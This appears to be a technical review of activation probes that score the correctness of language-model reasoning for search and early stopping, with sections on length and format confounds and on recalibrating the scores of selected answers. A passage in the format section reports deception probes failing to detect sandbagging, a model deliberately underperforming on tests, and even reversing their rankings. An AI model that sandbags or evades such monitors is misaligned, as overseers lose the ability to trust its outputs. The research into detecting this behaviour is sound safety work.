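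Most of this evidence comes from reward models. The most complete test of a probe on prefixes is ReProbe, by Ni and colleagues. The probe takes the activations from every layer of the language model for each token in the current step and compresses them with a linear layer. A small transformer layer then combines information across tokens, the results are averaged into one vector per step, and a two-layer network outputs a score for whether the step is correct. Another version uses attention weights and next-token scores instead of activations. Both versions have fewer than 10 million parameters.

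The training data were about 32,000 solutions, three for each of 10,800 mathematics problems. Either the much larger DeepSeek-R1 or the model that wrote the solutions labelled each step, with the correct final answer available for reference. ReProbe therefore estimates whether the latest step is correct, not whether the final answer will be. Its scores are also not meant as calibrated probabilities. Wrong steps were rare, so training gave them three times the weight of correct ones. As a result, the ideal score for a step with a 10% chance of being wrong would indicate a 25% chance.

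The next table compares the two activation-based versions with the two strongest process reward models on Qwen3-8B. The error-detection column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that ranks every wrong step above every correct one. The benchmarks cover mathematics, planning, science, and general knowledge. Best-of-N used ten candidates, or five for planning.

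| Scorer | Detecting wrong steps | Best-of-N accuracy (8 benchmarks) | Beam search accuracy (7 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random detection, one sample) | 0.28 | 59.8% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800k | 0.56 | 61.0% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.57 | 61.5% | 70.7% |
| ReProbe, model's own labels | 0.60 | 62.3% | 73.2% |
| ReProbe, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.58 | 61.9% | 76.6% |

These are good results for a scorer several hundred times smaller than its competitors. Its advantage in detecting wrong steps came from planning and general questions, while the reward models were slightly better in mathematics, the subject of all the training data. A simpler linear probe, trained on token labels, averaged 0.12 lower than ReProbe. In best-of-N, all four scorers were far below the limit of 76%, the average share of questions with at least one correct candidate.

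Beam search raised average accuracy but lowered it on MATH. A single sample from Qwen3-8B was right 92.4% of the time, while beam search scored 86.8% and 84.1% with the two versions of ReProbe in the table, and 89.8% and 88.1% with the reward models. The largest gains were in calendar planning, where accuracy rose from 23.5% to as much as 48.0%, and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate proofs, where it rose from 74.1% to as much as 95.6%. The proofs were judged by DeepSeek-R1 rather than a formal proof checker. DeepSeek-R1 had also labelled the training steps for the best-performing probe, although searches guided by the reward models improved by about 20 points on ProofNet too.

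ReProbe did not show the harm that Fadeeva and colleagues found with step scores outside mathematics. One possible reason is the stronger generator. If a model nearly always finishes correctly from a correct prefix, correct steps and a correct outcome are almost the same thing.

Detecting wrong steps and choosing correct answers differ more for reasoning models, which often make a mistake and then correct it. Ni and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B in its thinking mode, treating each sentence as a step. The probe detected wrong steps better than any of the reward models in that test (0.45 against 0.43 for the best of them), but its best-of-ten accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 63.0% for the best reward model. Choosing the answer that Qwen gave the highest probability also scored 60.6%.

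### Checking the same answer many times

Some programs check a single line of reasoning repeatedly and stop once the score is high enough. This creates another way to select an error. Suppose a model holds on to a wrong answer while it rechecks its work, and a probe scores that answer ten times. Each time, the score has a 5% chance of passing the threshold by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one check passes is

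1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Successive scores are usually correlated because the activations come from the same line of reasoning, and this correlation lowers the share of wrong answers that pass at least once. If the scores are normally distributed and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the share is about 25%. It falls to about 12% with a correlation of 0.9, and to 5% with identical scores, the same as for a single check.

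The rule for combining checks matters as well as their number. A program that requires an answer to pass all ten checks will accept very few wrong answers, but if each check has an independent 5% chance of rejecting a right answer, the program will reject about 40% of the right ones. Beam search is closer to this case because a prefix must survive every round.

Zhang and colleagues tested stopping at the first intermediate answer whose probe score passed a threshold and returning that answer. R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote long reasoning traces for MATH problems, with about seven intermediate answers per trace.

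| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 88.6% | none |
| Score above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Score above 0.85 | 88.2% | about 24% |

The difference between 88.6% and 88.2% is about two problems. A threshold of 0.80 gave 87.4%, while a rule that always stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% with a similar number of tokens. The probe therefore did more than shorten the trace.

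MATH is a favourable case for this method because the model's intermediate answers were mostly right and the probe was well calibrated. On AIME, most intermediate answers were wrong, each trace had about 11 of them, and probes trained on other datasets were poorly calibrated. A threshold of 0.85 could let through many more wrong answers there. Zhang and colleagues did not test early stopping on AIME, and did not report how often the program stopped at a right answer.

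### Finding the step where an answer is lost

A search would benefit from a probe whose score dropped as soon as a prefix could no longer succeed. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B behave this way on hard mathematics problems, but did not use the probes for search. They used rollouts to sort wrong answers into those where a correct answer was out of reach from the start, those that were lost at a particular step, and those that were still recoverable at the end. They counted a prefix as lost if the estimated chance of success was at most 10% there and at every later point they tested.

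Their main probe is a small transformer that reads activations from two layers at each step. They trained it to predict whether the final answer was right. It did this fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models and an ECE of 0.014 for the smaller and 0.024 for the larger. Yet at the end of the trace, it gave most of the wrong answers a score of at least 0.5:

| Kind of wrong answer | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
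|---|---|---|
| Out of reach from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Lost at a particular step | 71% | 81% |
| Still recoverable at the end | 49% | 47% |

Even well-calibrated scores will be high for some wrong answers, since a fifth of the answers that score 0.8 should be wrong. But in Qwen3-8B, an answer that was already lost at some step outscored one that was still recoverable 76% of the time, so a search guided by these scores would tend to keep the lost answer.

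Probes were also generally no better than a simple rule at locating the step where the answer was lost. For Qwen3-4B, Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on complete traces to find this step, and it came within two steps 46.3% of the time. A rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the trace did so 46.9% of the time, because most losses happen late. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs, although averaging five probes beat it by 2.6 points in one of two setups. For Qwen3-8B, a different probe, trained on success rates from rollouts, scored 43%, compared with 50% for the rule.

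The measurements may understate what the activations contain. The "right" step came from only 4 to 16 rollouts per prefix, so it was uncertain. For about half of the traces, the activation saved for the final step came from an earlier step.

Training on rollouts changed which wrong answers scored highest. Another probe used the same activations, but its labels for wrong answers were the success rates measured at each prefix instead of the final result. In Qwen3-8B, this probe scored lost answers above recoverable ones only 40% of the time. It was worse overall at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its training differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the only reason for the change.

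## Probe directions that follow surface features instead of correctness

The probes that Subhnil's team tested were generally no better than a rule based on trace length at finding the step where an answer was lost. Length is also easy to read from activations, so a probe that seems to detect correctness may partly be measuring length. The same is true of format, topic, and whether an answer ends with a proper final-answer line. These features can predict correctness well on ordinary answers but badly on answers that a search selects.

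### How surface features get into a probe

Logistic regression gives weight to anything that separates right answers from wrong ones in the training data. Suppose the directions in an activation are uncorrelated and normally distributed, with the same variance for right and wrong answers. The best weight on each direction is then

weight = (average among right answers − average among wrong answers) / variance within each group

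Suppose one direction carries evidence about the reasoning and another carries length, and both have a gap of 0.5 and a variance of 1. Both get a weight of 0.5, so they matter equally for typical answers. But lengths often have a long tail, and an answer six standard deviations longer than average gains 3 on the logit from its length alone. If the evidence about the reasoning is normally distributed, it adds more than 1.5 in only about one answer in 700.

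Response length can strongly predict made-up content. For one model in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of responses with made-up content rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that length alone often detects made-up content as well as more sophisticated methods do.

Sometimes the labels depend on length. In Kirin's first test on GSM8K, three measures of length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.75 for a probe on the activations. But the model had to stop after 224 tokens, and the grading counted many unfinished solutions as wrong. On 600 other problems, this procedure would have marked 747 of 2,400 answers wrong although they were right. A probe trained on such labels can learn to give long answers lower scores, which raises its AUROC on a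 test with the same labels. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) points out that a bias shared by the score and the label shifts AUROC systematically, so a larger test set doesn't remove the error.

All the candidates for a question share its topic, so topic, like difficulty, can raise a probe's pooled AUROC but cannot affect which candidate the probe selects. Length and format can affect selection because they differ between answers to the same question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the share of correct answers was 62%, 33% and 20% in three categories of question. Activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 points over a baseline that used the category and other features of the prompt, and this gain was within the noise.

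A direction can encode the presence of an answer rather than its correctness. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, measured how activations changed when they added the right answer after a multiple-choice science question. The average change was very consistent across questions. But when they scored each option by how far its activation lay along the direction of this average change, the top option was right only 26% to 35% of the time in three small models. The option to which the model gave the highest probability was right more often, 35% to 44% of the time.

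The problem was that adding any answer, right or wrong, moved the activation in much the same way. A direction based on the difference between right and wrong answers reached 45% to 67%. At another layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the two directions were nearly the same and both worked.

### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

In an invented example, a model writes answers of 100, 300 or 900 tokens, in the same proportions for every question. The 100-token answers are correct 50% of the time, the 300-token answers 70%, and the 900-token answers 40%. The training set has 495 answers of 100 tokens, 495 of 300 and 10 of 900. The probe's score depends only on answer length.

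Longer answers are better in 99% of the training data, so logistic regression learns to score longer answers higher. It gives the three lengths scores of 0.53, 0.66 and 0.91, and the answers that score 0.91 are wrong more often than the others.

On ordinary answers, this hardly shows. The ECE is 0.04 and the AUROC is 0.598. Moving the 900-token answers from the top of the ranking to the bottom, where they belong, would raise the AUROC only to 0.606. Best-of-N makes the error much more visible:

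| Candidates (N) | Selected answers with 900 tokens | Average score of selected answers | Selected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.66 | 68% |
| 16 | 15% | 0.70 | 66% |
| 64 | 47% | 0.78 | 56% |
| 256 | 92% | 0.89 | 42% |

With four candidates, the probe improves accuracy because it mostly chooses 300-token answers over 100-token ones. With 256, it does worse than choosing at random, while the average score of the answers it chooses approaches 0.9. Unlike the optimizer's curse, this failure doesn't require random error in the scores, since every 900-token answer gets the same wrong score.

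The relation between response length and correctness can also reverse in real data. *HalluCXR* (2026) measured how often vision-language models made up findings when they described chest X-rays. The rate was 59% in the shortest fifth of responses, 35% in the next fifth, and then 75%, 93% and 97%. A line fitted only to the two shortest groups would favour longer responses, even though the rate rises with length in the remaining groups. However, the high rate among the shortest responses came partly from one model, so the reversal may reflect the mix of models more than the behaviour of any one of them.

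### Selecting answers by length and format alone

Kirin tested directly whether a probe selects answers better than surface features do. Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token, answered each synthetic logic question four times with "True", "False" or "Unknown". A linear probe on the complete answers chose one of the four. A competing selector used only the answer's length, one length ratio, whether the answer had a final-answer line, and whether it had hit the token limit. The table covers only questions that received both right and wrong answers.

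| Candidates | Questions | Right by random choice (expected) | Right with probe | Right with length and format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any four answers | 39 | 23.0 | 34 | 35 |
| Four answers with a readable final choice | 32 | 20.7 | 27 | 24 |

The last column makes the probe's high score on the first set of candidates less impressive. For 34 of the 39 questions, at least one candidate had no readable final choice and therefore counted as wrong. For 26 of them, avoiding such candidates was enough to guarantee a right answer. The probe may have learned more than this, but the test could provide little evidence of it.

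For the second set, Kirin resampled until every question had four readable answers, without checking whether they were right. The probe then led by three questions. The samples are very small, and the 95% interval for the probe's advantage runs from 6 percentage points behind to 25 points ahead, so the experiment does not show whether the probe adds nothing beyond surface features or adds a good deal.

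Another of Kirin's experiments removed total length as a cue by using only the first 48 tokens of each answer, before the model had stated a conclusion. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. A simple classifier that counted words and letter sequences in the same text did so 75% of the time. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of pairs where the wrong answer would reach its conclusion sooner, but in only 52% of the others. The probe seems to have picked up signs that the model was about to answer too quickly, although Kirin ran this check only after seeing the main result.

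Li and Zhu found a clearer advantage for activations. They trained their probe to rank right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem, and it matched or beat a text-only verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. When they compared different inputs, a text-only verifier had a within-question AUROC of 0.52, well below every version that used activations. The text-only verifier could also have learned length and format, so these features probably don't explain most of the probe's advantage in that comparison.

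### What happens when the format changes

Changing the format of a prompt can show what a probe has learned. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. The two groups had matching length distributions, so the probe could not tell them apart by length. When another model rewrote user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as benchmark questions. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the structure, had almost no effect.

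Devbunova then trained a probe on both kinds of request in both formats, which reduced the error from 94.5% to 7.2%. This shows that the activations already contained the information, and that the original probe could fit its training data without using it. The test used the same four groups as the training, so the new probe might not work on a fifth.

Deception probes have failed even more badly. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, released responses by Llama-3.3-70B labelled honest or deceptive. A researcher later ran these texts through five smaller models, averaged the activations over each response, and trained linear probes on role-playing dialogues. The researcher then used the probes to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Probes in these experiments had an average AUROC of about 0.9 on held-out examples from the dataset used for training. On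 the sandbagging data, the role-playing probes had AUROCs between 0.16 and 0.27, so they usually gave honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

Reversing the scores would give an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.84, but knowing to reverse them would require labelled examples from the new dataset. The difference in format is one possible cause, since the role-playing data were free dialogue and the sandbagging data were structured multiple-choice answers.

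A follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B replaced each of 912 sandbagging responses with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer. It used one probe for activations averaged over the whole response and another for the last four tokens.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Last four tokens | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The choice of tokens determined whether the original ranking was reversed and whether the fixed sentence helped or hurt. This doesn't prove that format caused the reversal, because the fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning. In earlier trials, deleting only the markup tags did not meaningfully help. Neither experiment involved search or predicting correctness, but many probes used for search also average activations this way.

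A probe may rely only partly on surface cues. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which capabilities a request called for. Their accuracy fell from 94.0% on the ordinary test to 60.5% on 220 requests with misleading wording, while a word-counting classifier fell from 83.3% to 38.6%. The probes still led by 22 points on the misleading requests, so they had learned something besides the wording.

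### Testing for surface features

The easiest test is to train a selector on surface features alone and have it choose from the same candidates as the probe. Its features should include anything a script can extract, such as length, number of steps, the presence of a final-answer line and whether the model ran out of tokens. As in Kirin's test, the comparison should use only questions with both right and wrong candidates.

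The baseline has to be strong. Subhnil and colleagues used a tree-based classifier on eleven features of the text, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked. It predicted the final result with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78, while the probe reached 0.81. They had decided in advance that only a lead of 0.05 would count as evidence that the probe used information in the activations, and the probe's lead was smaller. A linear classifier on the same features did worse than the tree-based one, so using it as the baseline would have made the probe's lead look larger.

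A probe meant to combine activations with surface features can also end up using almost only the activations. Kirin at first compressed 24,576 activation values and a handful of surface features together, which left the surface features with about 0.01% of the weight in one dataset. Kirin's later versions compress only the activations and add the surface features afterwards.

A probe can beat a baseline built on surface features and still rely on those features. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to tell which of two replies a person had preferred. On 8,000 held-out pairs, a linear probe was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for picking the longer reply and 52.9% for a regression on length and the size of the activations. Kirin points out that the probe's lead of almost nine points over the regression rules out the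 simplest explanation, that the probe only tracks length, but doesn't measure how much the probe relies on length.

The same paper has an example of a cue that no length baseline would catch, the order of the replies. An earlier evaluator, a small neural network that read both replies, seemed to be 94.9% accurate when the preferred reply always came first. Its accuracy was 19.2% when the order was swapped. When Kirin combined each pair's scores from the two orders, the preferred reply came out ahead in 64.7% of pairs.

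Comparing candidates with about the same length and the same format measures a probe's reliance on those features more directly. If the probe still ranks correct answers above wrong ones, length and format cannot be the reason. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a coarser version of this test, measuring a detector's AUROC separately in each quarter of response lengths. The AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four quarters, but 0.865 in the longest tenth of responses, which had only 31 examples. If a search favours long answers, the longest tenth is the most important group to test with more data.

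*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a way to remove length from the activations instead. A regression predicts each of the 2,560 activation values from prompt length, and the probe receives only the residuals. This removes linear effects, but a value that depends nonlinearly on length still carries some information about it. For a search, the regression should use answer length, because prompt length is the same for every candidate.

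None of these tests covers the selected answers unless someone labels them. In the invented example with N = 64, about half of the selected answers have 900 tokens and are right 40% of the time, while nearly all the others have 300 tokens and are right 70% of the time. The probe's scores imply that the longer answers are right more often. With 100 labelled selected answers, the 30-point gap would have a standard error of about 10 points, so a fairly small sample would probably reveal the problem.

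### When length is good evidence

A probe that tracks solution length can give a search useful information about correctness. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) includes the rule "choose the shortest solution" among its baselines, because wrong solutions to Countdown, a number puzzle, are often long. The model keeps trying new approaches when it cannot find the answer. A missing final-answer line is even stronger evidence that a solution will be marked wrong if the grader counts such solutions as incorrect.

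A correlation between score and length does not prove that the score depends on length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested a confidence score based on the first token of the answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the score's correlation with length was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models, but only −0.02 to −0.04 after controlling for correctness, because wrong answers were longer and had lower confidence. On TriviaQA, the correlation stayed at about −0.17 after the same control for two of the three models, so the score seemed to depend somewhat on length.

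Length stops being good evidence of correctness when the relationship between them changes but the probe's weight on length stays the same. This can happen when a search reaches unusually long answers, as in the invented example, or when someone changes the setup. A probe that learned to give long answers lower scores under Kirin's 224-token limit would keep doing so after the limit was raised, although many of those answers would now be correct.

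Extra length alone should not make a reward model or a probe prefer a wrong answer to a right one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five text-based reward models against this standard on GSM8K, using a wrong answer, a right answer of similar length, and a padded version of the right answer that was nearly three times as long. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose training data had been chosen to prevent this, penalised padding so much that they more often preferred the wrong answer.

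To correct this, they computed the average difference p between the activations of padded and concise right answers, scaled it to length 1, and removed that direction from each activation h inside the reward model:

h_new = h − (p·h)p

In best-of-64 on GSM8K, removing the direction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correlation was already weak, so there was little to gain, and removing the direction may also have removed some of the legitimate evidence that length provides.

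## Recalibrating scores for selected candidates

Removing a length direction changes how a scorer ranks answers. Recalibration is a simpler remedy that leaves the probe unchanged and converts each score into a better estimate of the chance that the answer is right. It doesn't help a search pick better answers, but it can make the scores of selected candidates accurate, only if the correction was fitted to such candidates.

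### Three standard corrections

Let z be the probe's logit, w·h + b, so that its raw score is sigmoid(z). The two simplest corrections, in the form given by *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), are

temperature scaling: p = sigmoid(z / T), with T > 0

Platt scaling: p = sigmoid(a·z + c)

The constants come from labelled answers that the probe did not train on. The fit minimises the average log loss, which is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one.

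A logit of 2.2 gives a raw score of 0.90. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers it to 0.75, and Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and c = −0.5 lowers it to 0.65. A higher temperature pulls scores toward 0.5 but never past it. If a search on hard questions returns answers that all score above 0.5 but only 30% are right, no temperature can correct the scores. Platt scaling can, because a negative c lowers every logit and can bring scores below 0.5.

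Guo et al. (2017) called temperature scaling the simplest calibration method and often the most effective. Later results vary. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a model gave 184 answers a confidence of 0.99 or more, but only 82.1% of them were correct. Refitting the temperature lowered their average confidence to 0.830, which removed nearly all of the overconfidence. But in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), using temperature scaling instead of Platt scaling raised the expected calibration error by up to 0.19.

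Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower corrected score. Suppose equal numbers of answers score about 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 40%, 60%, 50% and 80% of them are right. The drop from 60% to 50% breaks the rule, so the usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, merges those two groups and assigns their average to both. The corrected scores are 0.40, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.80. Isotonic regression can fit any increasing curve, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) warns that it overfits more easily than Platt scaling.

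### What a correction can and cannot change

Platt scaling turns a linear probe into another linear probe with weights a·w and constant a·b + c. If a is positive, the new weights point in the same direction as the old ones, so the ranking of answers stays the same. Any increasing correction also preserves the ranking, so best-of-N returns the same answers as before. Isotonic regression can create ties, as between 0.7 and 0.8 above, but the program can break them with the raw scores.

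*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) shows that recalibration can greatly reduce calibration error without improving ranking. Language-model agents stated an average confidence of 0.79 across 23,391 answers, but only 52% of the answers were right. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.278 to 0.008, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.721 to 0.720.

Recalibration can change which solution wins when a search combines several scores. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.90 and 0.50, and another has 0.70 and 0.62. The products are 0.45 and 0.43, so the first solution wins. Temperature scaling each step score with T = 0.5 changes the products to 0.49 and 0.61, so the second wins. Scaling the final products instead would have kept the order.

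A better estimate of the winner's chance of being right can change what a program does with it, even when the winner stays the same. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining scores zero. Answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 0.8. A winner with a raw score of 0.85 clears that threshold, but if such winners are right only 65% of the time, answering loses 0.75 points on average. Similarly, a program that stops reasoning once a score is high enough can stop too early if the score is inflated.

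Calibrated scores also help a program decide whether to check a candidate or sample another. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study searches that can pay for a reliable check, such as running a program against hidden tests. If p is a candidate's true chance of passing given its score, the cheapest policy checks a candidate when p exceeds a threshold τ, which solves

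(cost of a check) × E[max(p − τ, 0)] = τ × (cost of a sample)

The expected compute needed to find a right answer is then the compute for one check divided by the threshold τ. For example, suppose a sample takes 1 unit of compute and a check takes 10. One candidate in ten has a 50% chance of passing, and the others have a 5% chance. Then τ is 0.25, so the program checks only the candidates with a 50% chance and uses 40 units on average to find a right answer. Checking every candidate would take about 116.

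Dughmi and colleagues also give a method that needs only the ranking. It works in rounds, each time sampling more candidates and checking more of the top-ranked ones. In tests with text-based reward models, the most efficient fixed plan that solved every problem used 2.9 times as many resources as this method in mathematics and 5.5 times as many in programming. However, the tests included only problems for which the model had produced at least one right answer (27 of 60 in mathematics), and the method keeps going until it finds one. A program can use a calibrated score to decide when to give up on a question, but a ranking only shows which candidate to check first.

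### Fitting the correction to winners

Fitting a correction on ordinary answers, which is the usual practice, can make the scores of winners less accurate. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this in *StartLux-Decision*, using text-based verifiers rather than probes. These verifiers are language models that read an answer and output a probability that it is right. When one 9-billion-parameter verifier gave scores between 0.8 and 0.9, 92% of ordinary answers were right, but only 78% of best-of-32 winners were. A correction fitted on ordinary answers would raise these scores to about 0.92, which is 14 points too high for the winners.

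After conventional calibration, winners at N = 16 were overconfident in 111 of 113 pairings of a verifier with an answer-writing model. Their overconfidence grew with N in all 126 runs.

Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, split the error into parts that need different remedies. Sort answers into bins by score. Let p_b be the share of ordinary answers in bin b and r_b their accuracy minus their average score, and let q_b and r′_b be the same quantities for winners. Then

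average error of winners = Σ p_b r_b + Σ (q_b − p_b) r_b + Σ q_b (r′_b − r_b)

The first sum is the error that ordinary answers already have. The second arises because winners fall into different bins from ordinary answers, and the third because winners have a different accuracy from ordinary answers with the same score. Recalibration on ordinary answers makes every r_b zero, which removes the first two sums and leaves the third. In the earlier example of a probe that detects only difficulty, the winners at N = 16 had an average score of 0.76 and an accuracy of 50%. The entire 26-point gap comes from the third sum, because the probe was perfectly calibrated on ordinary answers.

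Somani and colleagues studied relevance scores for Microsoft's search advertisements. Among advertisements that had passed a filter, the scores were too high by an average of 7.3 points in one region and 7.8 in another. The third sum contributed 7.5 and 7.0 points, respectively. They then fitted isotonic regression to about 500,000 advertisements that had passed the filter in an earlier week. In a live test, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by 60% in one region and 71% in the other.

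In best-of-N, the third sum can come from differences in question difficulty, which the competing candidates' scores partly reflect. Zhuang and colleagues took answers that their verifier scored between 0.8 and 0.9 and grouped them by the average score of the competing candidates. Accuracy was 75.6% where the competitors scored low, 93.4% in the middle group and 98.3% where they scored high.

For a probe, the matching procedure is:

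1. Fix N, the sampling temperature and the search method that the finished system will use.
2. Run that search on labelled questions that the probe did not train on.
3. Keep only the winner for each question, with its score, and mark it right or wrong.
4. Fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression to these winners.
5. Run the same search on other labelled questions and compare the winners' corrected scores with their accuracy.
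6. Repeat all of this when N, the temperature or the search method changes.

Zhuang and colleagues used a richer correction, a logistic regression on the winner's score, the average score of all the candidates, N and log N, followed by isotonic regression. The average score gives some information about the question's difficulty. With the conventional correction, the winners' scores were between 0.8 and 14.6 points too high on average, depending on the verifier and N. With the new one, the average error ranged from 1.2 points too low to 0.3 too high. Because the fit used N = 1, 4 and 16 and the tests covered values from 2 to 32, a correction that includes N may not need a new fit for every budget. However, overestimates at some scores can cancel underestimates at others in these averages.

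The correction also depends on the questions. When Zhuang and colleagues fitted corrections on one distribution and applied them to new datasets, scores across their selection and routing tests were still up to 6.1 points too high.

Somani and colleagues point out that a correction can change the population it was fitted to. If a beam search discards prefixes below a fixed score, or a program stops when it reaches one, the corrected scores select different candidates, and the correction has to be fitted again. Plain best-of-N doesn't have this problem because the winners stay the same.

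Even accurately corrected scores may be of little use. In the earlier example of a probe that scores only length, the 900-token winners at N = 64 had higher scores than the 300-token ones but were right less often. Isotonic regression cannot reverse that order, so it would merge the two groups and give every winner a score of about 0.56, which is right on average but does not separate good winners from bad ones.

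### How many labels this takes

Each question supplies one winner. With 500 winners and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

That is enough to detect the 14-point gap above, but not to estimate a detailed calibration curve. Five bins of 100 winners each would have standard errors of up to 5 points. Platt scaling is safer at this sample size because it fits only two parameters.

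At N = 64, the 500 winners require 32,000 sampled answers. If people do the grading, they need to grade only the winners. If grading is automatic, it makes sense to label every answer, because the same pool then gives results for every smaller N. With K labelled answers to a question, ranked from the lowest score to the highest, the chance that the answer at rank j wins a random draw of N is

C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N)

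where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Gui and colleagues use this formula to calculate best-of-N accuracy without repeating the search. It makes full use of the answers, but the number of questions still limits precision, since answers to one question share its difficulty.

A threshold for abstaining needs its own test on winners. Zhuang and colleagues looked for thresholds that would keep errors to at most 5% of accepted answers, with 95% confidence under an exact binomial test. Passing this test takes at least 59 accepted answers with no errors, or 93 with one error. At N = 16, more than 5% of accepted winners were wrong in 44 of 67 pairings when the thresholds had been tested on ordinary answers, and in none when they had been tested on winners.

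The difference was larger at higher N. With three verifiers and best-of-256, the error rates among accepted winners were 12.9%, 11.6% and 7.8% when thresholds were tested on ordinary answers, and 3.4%, 3.3% and 3.7% when they were tested on winners.

### Limiting N when the top scores go wrong

Recalibration can reveal that a search's winners are bad, but the search will still return them. Lowering N changes which answers win. Gui and colleagues propose a statistic for deciding when to lower N and tested it on the PPE collection, which has 32 answers per problem. For each problem, they take the share of right answers among the four with the highest scores and subtract the share among all 32. If 16 of the 32 are right but only one of the top four is, the result is 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. The statistic is the average of these differences over all problems. It depends only on ranks, so recalibrating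 the scores cannot hide a fault.

They computed the statistic on half of the problems. If it was negative, they limited N to whichever of eight values from 1 to 32 gave the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise, N stayed at 32. They measured the result on the other half, then swapped the halves.

Across all 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, the limit raised accuracy on unseen problems by an average of 0.85 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 1.7). In the six combinations with a negative statistic, the gain was 9.2 points (interval 5.2 to 13.8). Those six account for essentially all of the average gain, since 6 × 9.2 ≈ 65 × 0.85.

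The size of the gain has more to do with the scorers than with fine control of N. In four of the six combinations, accuracy was highest at N = 1, so the best choice was not to use the reward model at all. A softer rule, which picks at random from all 32 answers but favours higher-scoring ones, gained 9.2 points on the same six combinations.

All of this evidence comes from text-based reward models, but the calculation would work unchanged for a probe. However, the top four of 32 answers cover the top eighth of scores, which matters most for N around 8. A probe that fails only in the top 1% of its scores could pass this test and still mislead a search at N = 64. Detecting that failure would take hundreds of labelled answers per question.

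### Conformal prediction and probes that change as they read

Conformal prediction turns any score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. In its simplest form, it takes labelled examples that the model did not train on and gives each a number that is larger when the model's prediction was worse. With 99 such examples and an allowed error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest number. If a new example comes from the same source, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the cutoff at most 10% of the time. The guarantee holds regardless of how good the model is.

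However, the guarantee holds only on average over all new examples. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that it can fail badly for examples selected because they look interesting. The remedy it describes is to compute the cutoff only from labelled examples that would also have been selected, which is the same idea as fitting a correction to winners.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to early stopping in *Online Reasoning Calibration*. A probe scores each step of a long line of reasoning, and the program stops and returns the current answer when the score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, they start with a strict one, run the whole procedure on labelled problems and count how often it stops too early. They then try looser thresholds in turn, as long as a binomial test rejects the hypothesis that the true error rate is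 at or above the target. With 1,000 problems and a target of 10%, a threshold passes if it causes at most about 84 errors. Because each run includes all the repeated checks, the error count already includes cases where one of the many scores reaches the threshold by mistake.

They also let the probe change while it is in use. The probe is a logistic regression on the average last-layer activation of each step. If a step's score s is below the threshold, the program treats the step as an example of an unsolved problem and adjusts the weights to lower its score:

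w_new = w − 2η · s²(1 − s) · h

where h is the step's activation and η is a small constant. Later steps with similar activations then score lower too, while a step with a different kind of activation is less affected. The probe thus becomes more sensitive to a change in the reasoning, such as the one that might accompany finding the answer. The weights return to their starting values for each new problem. Training chooses starting values that work well after these updates.

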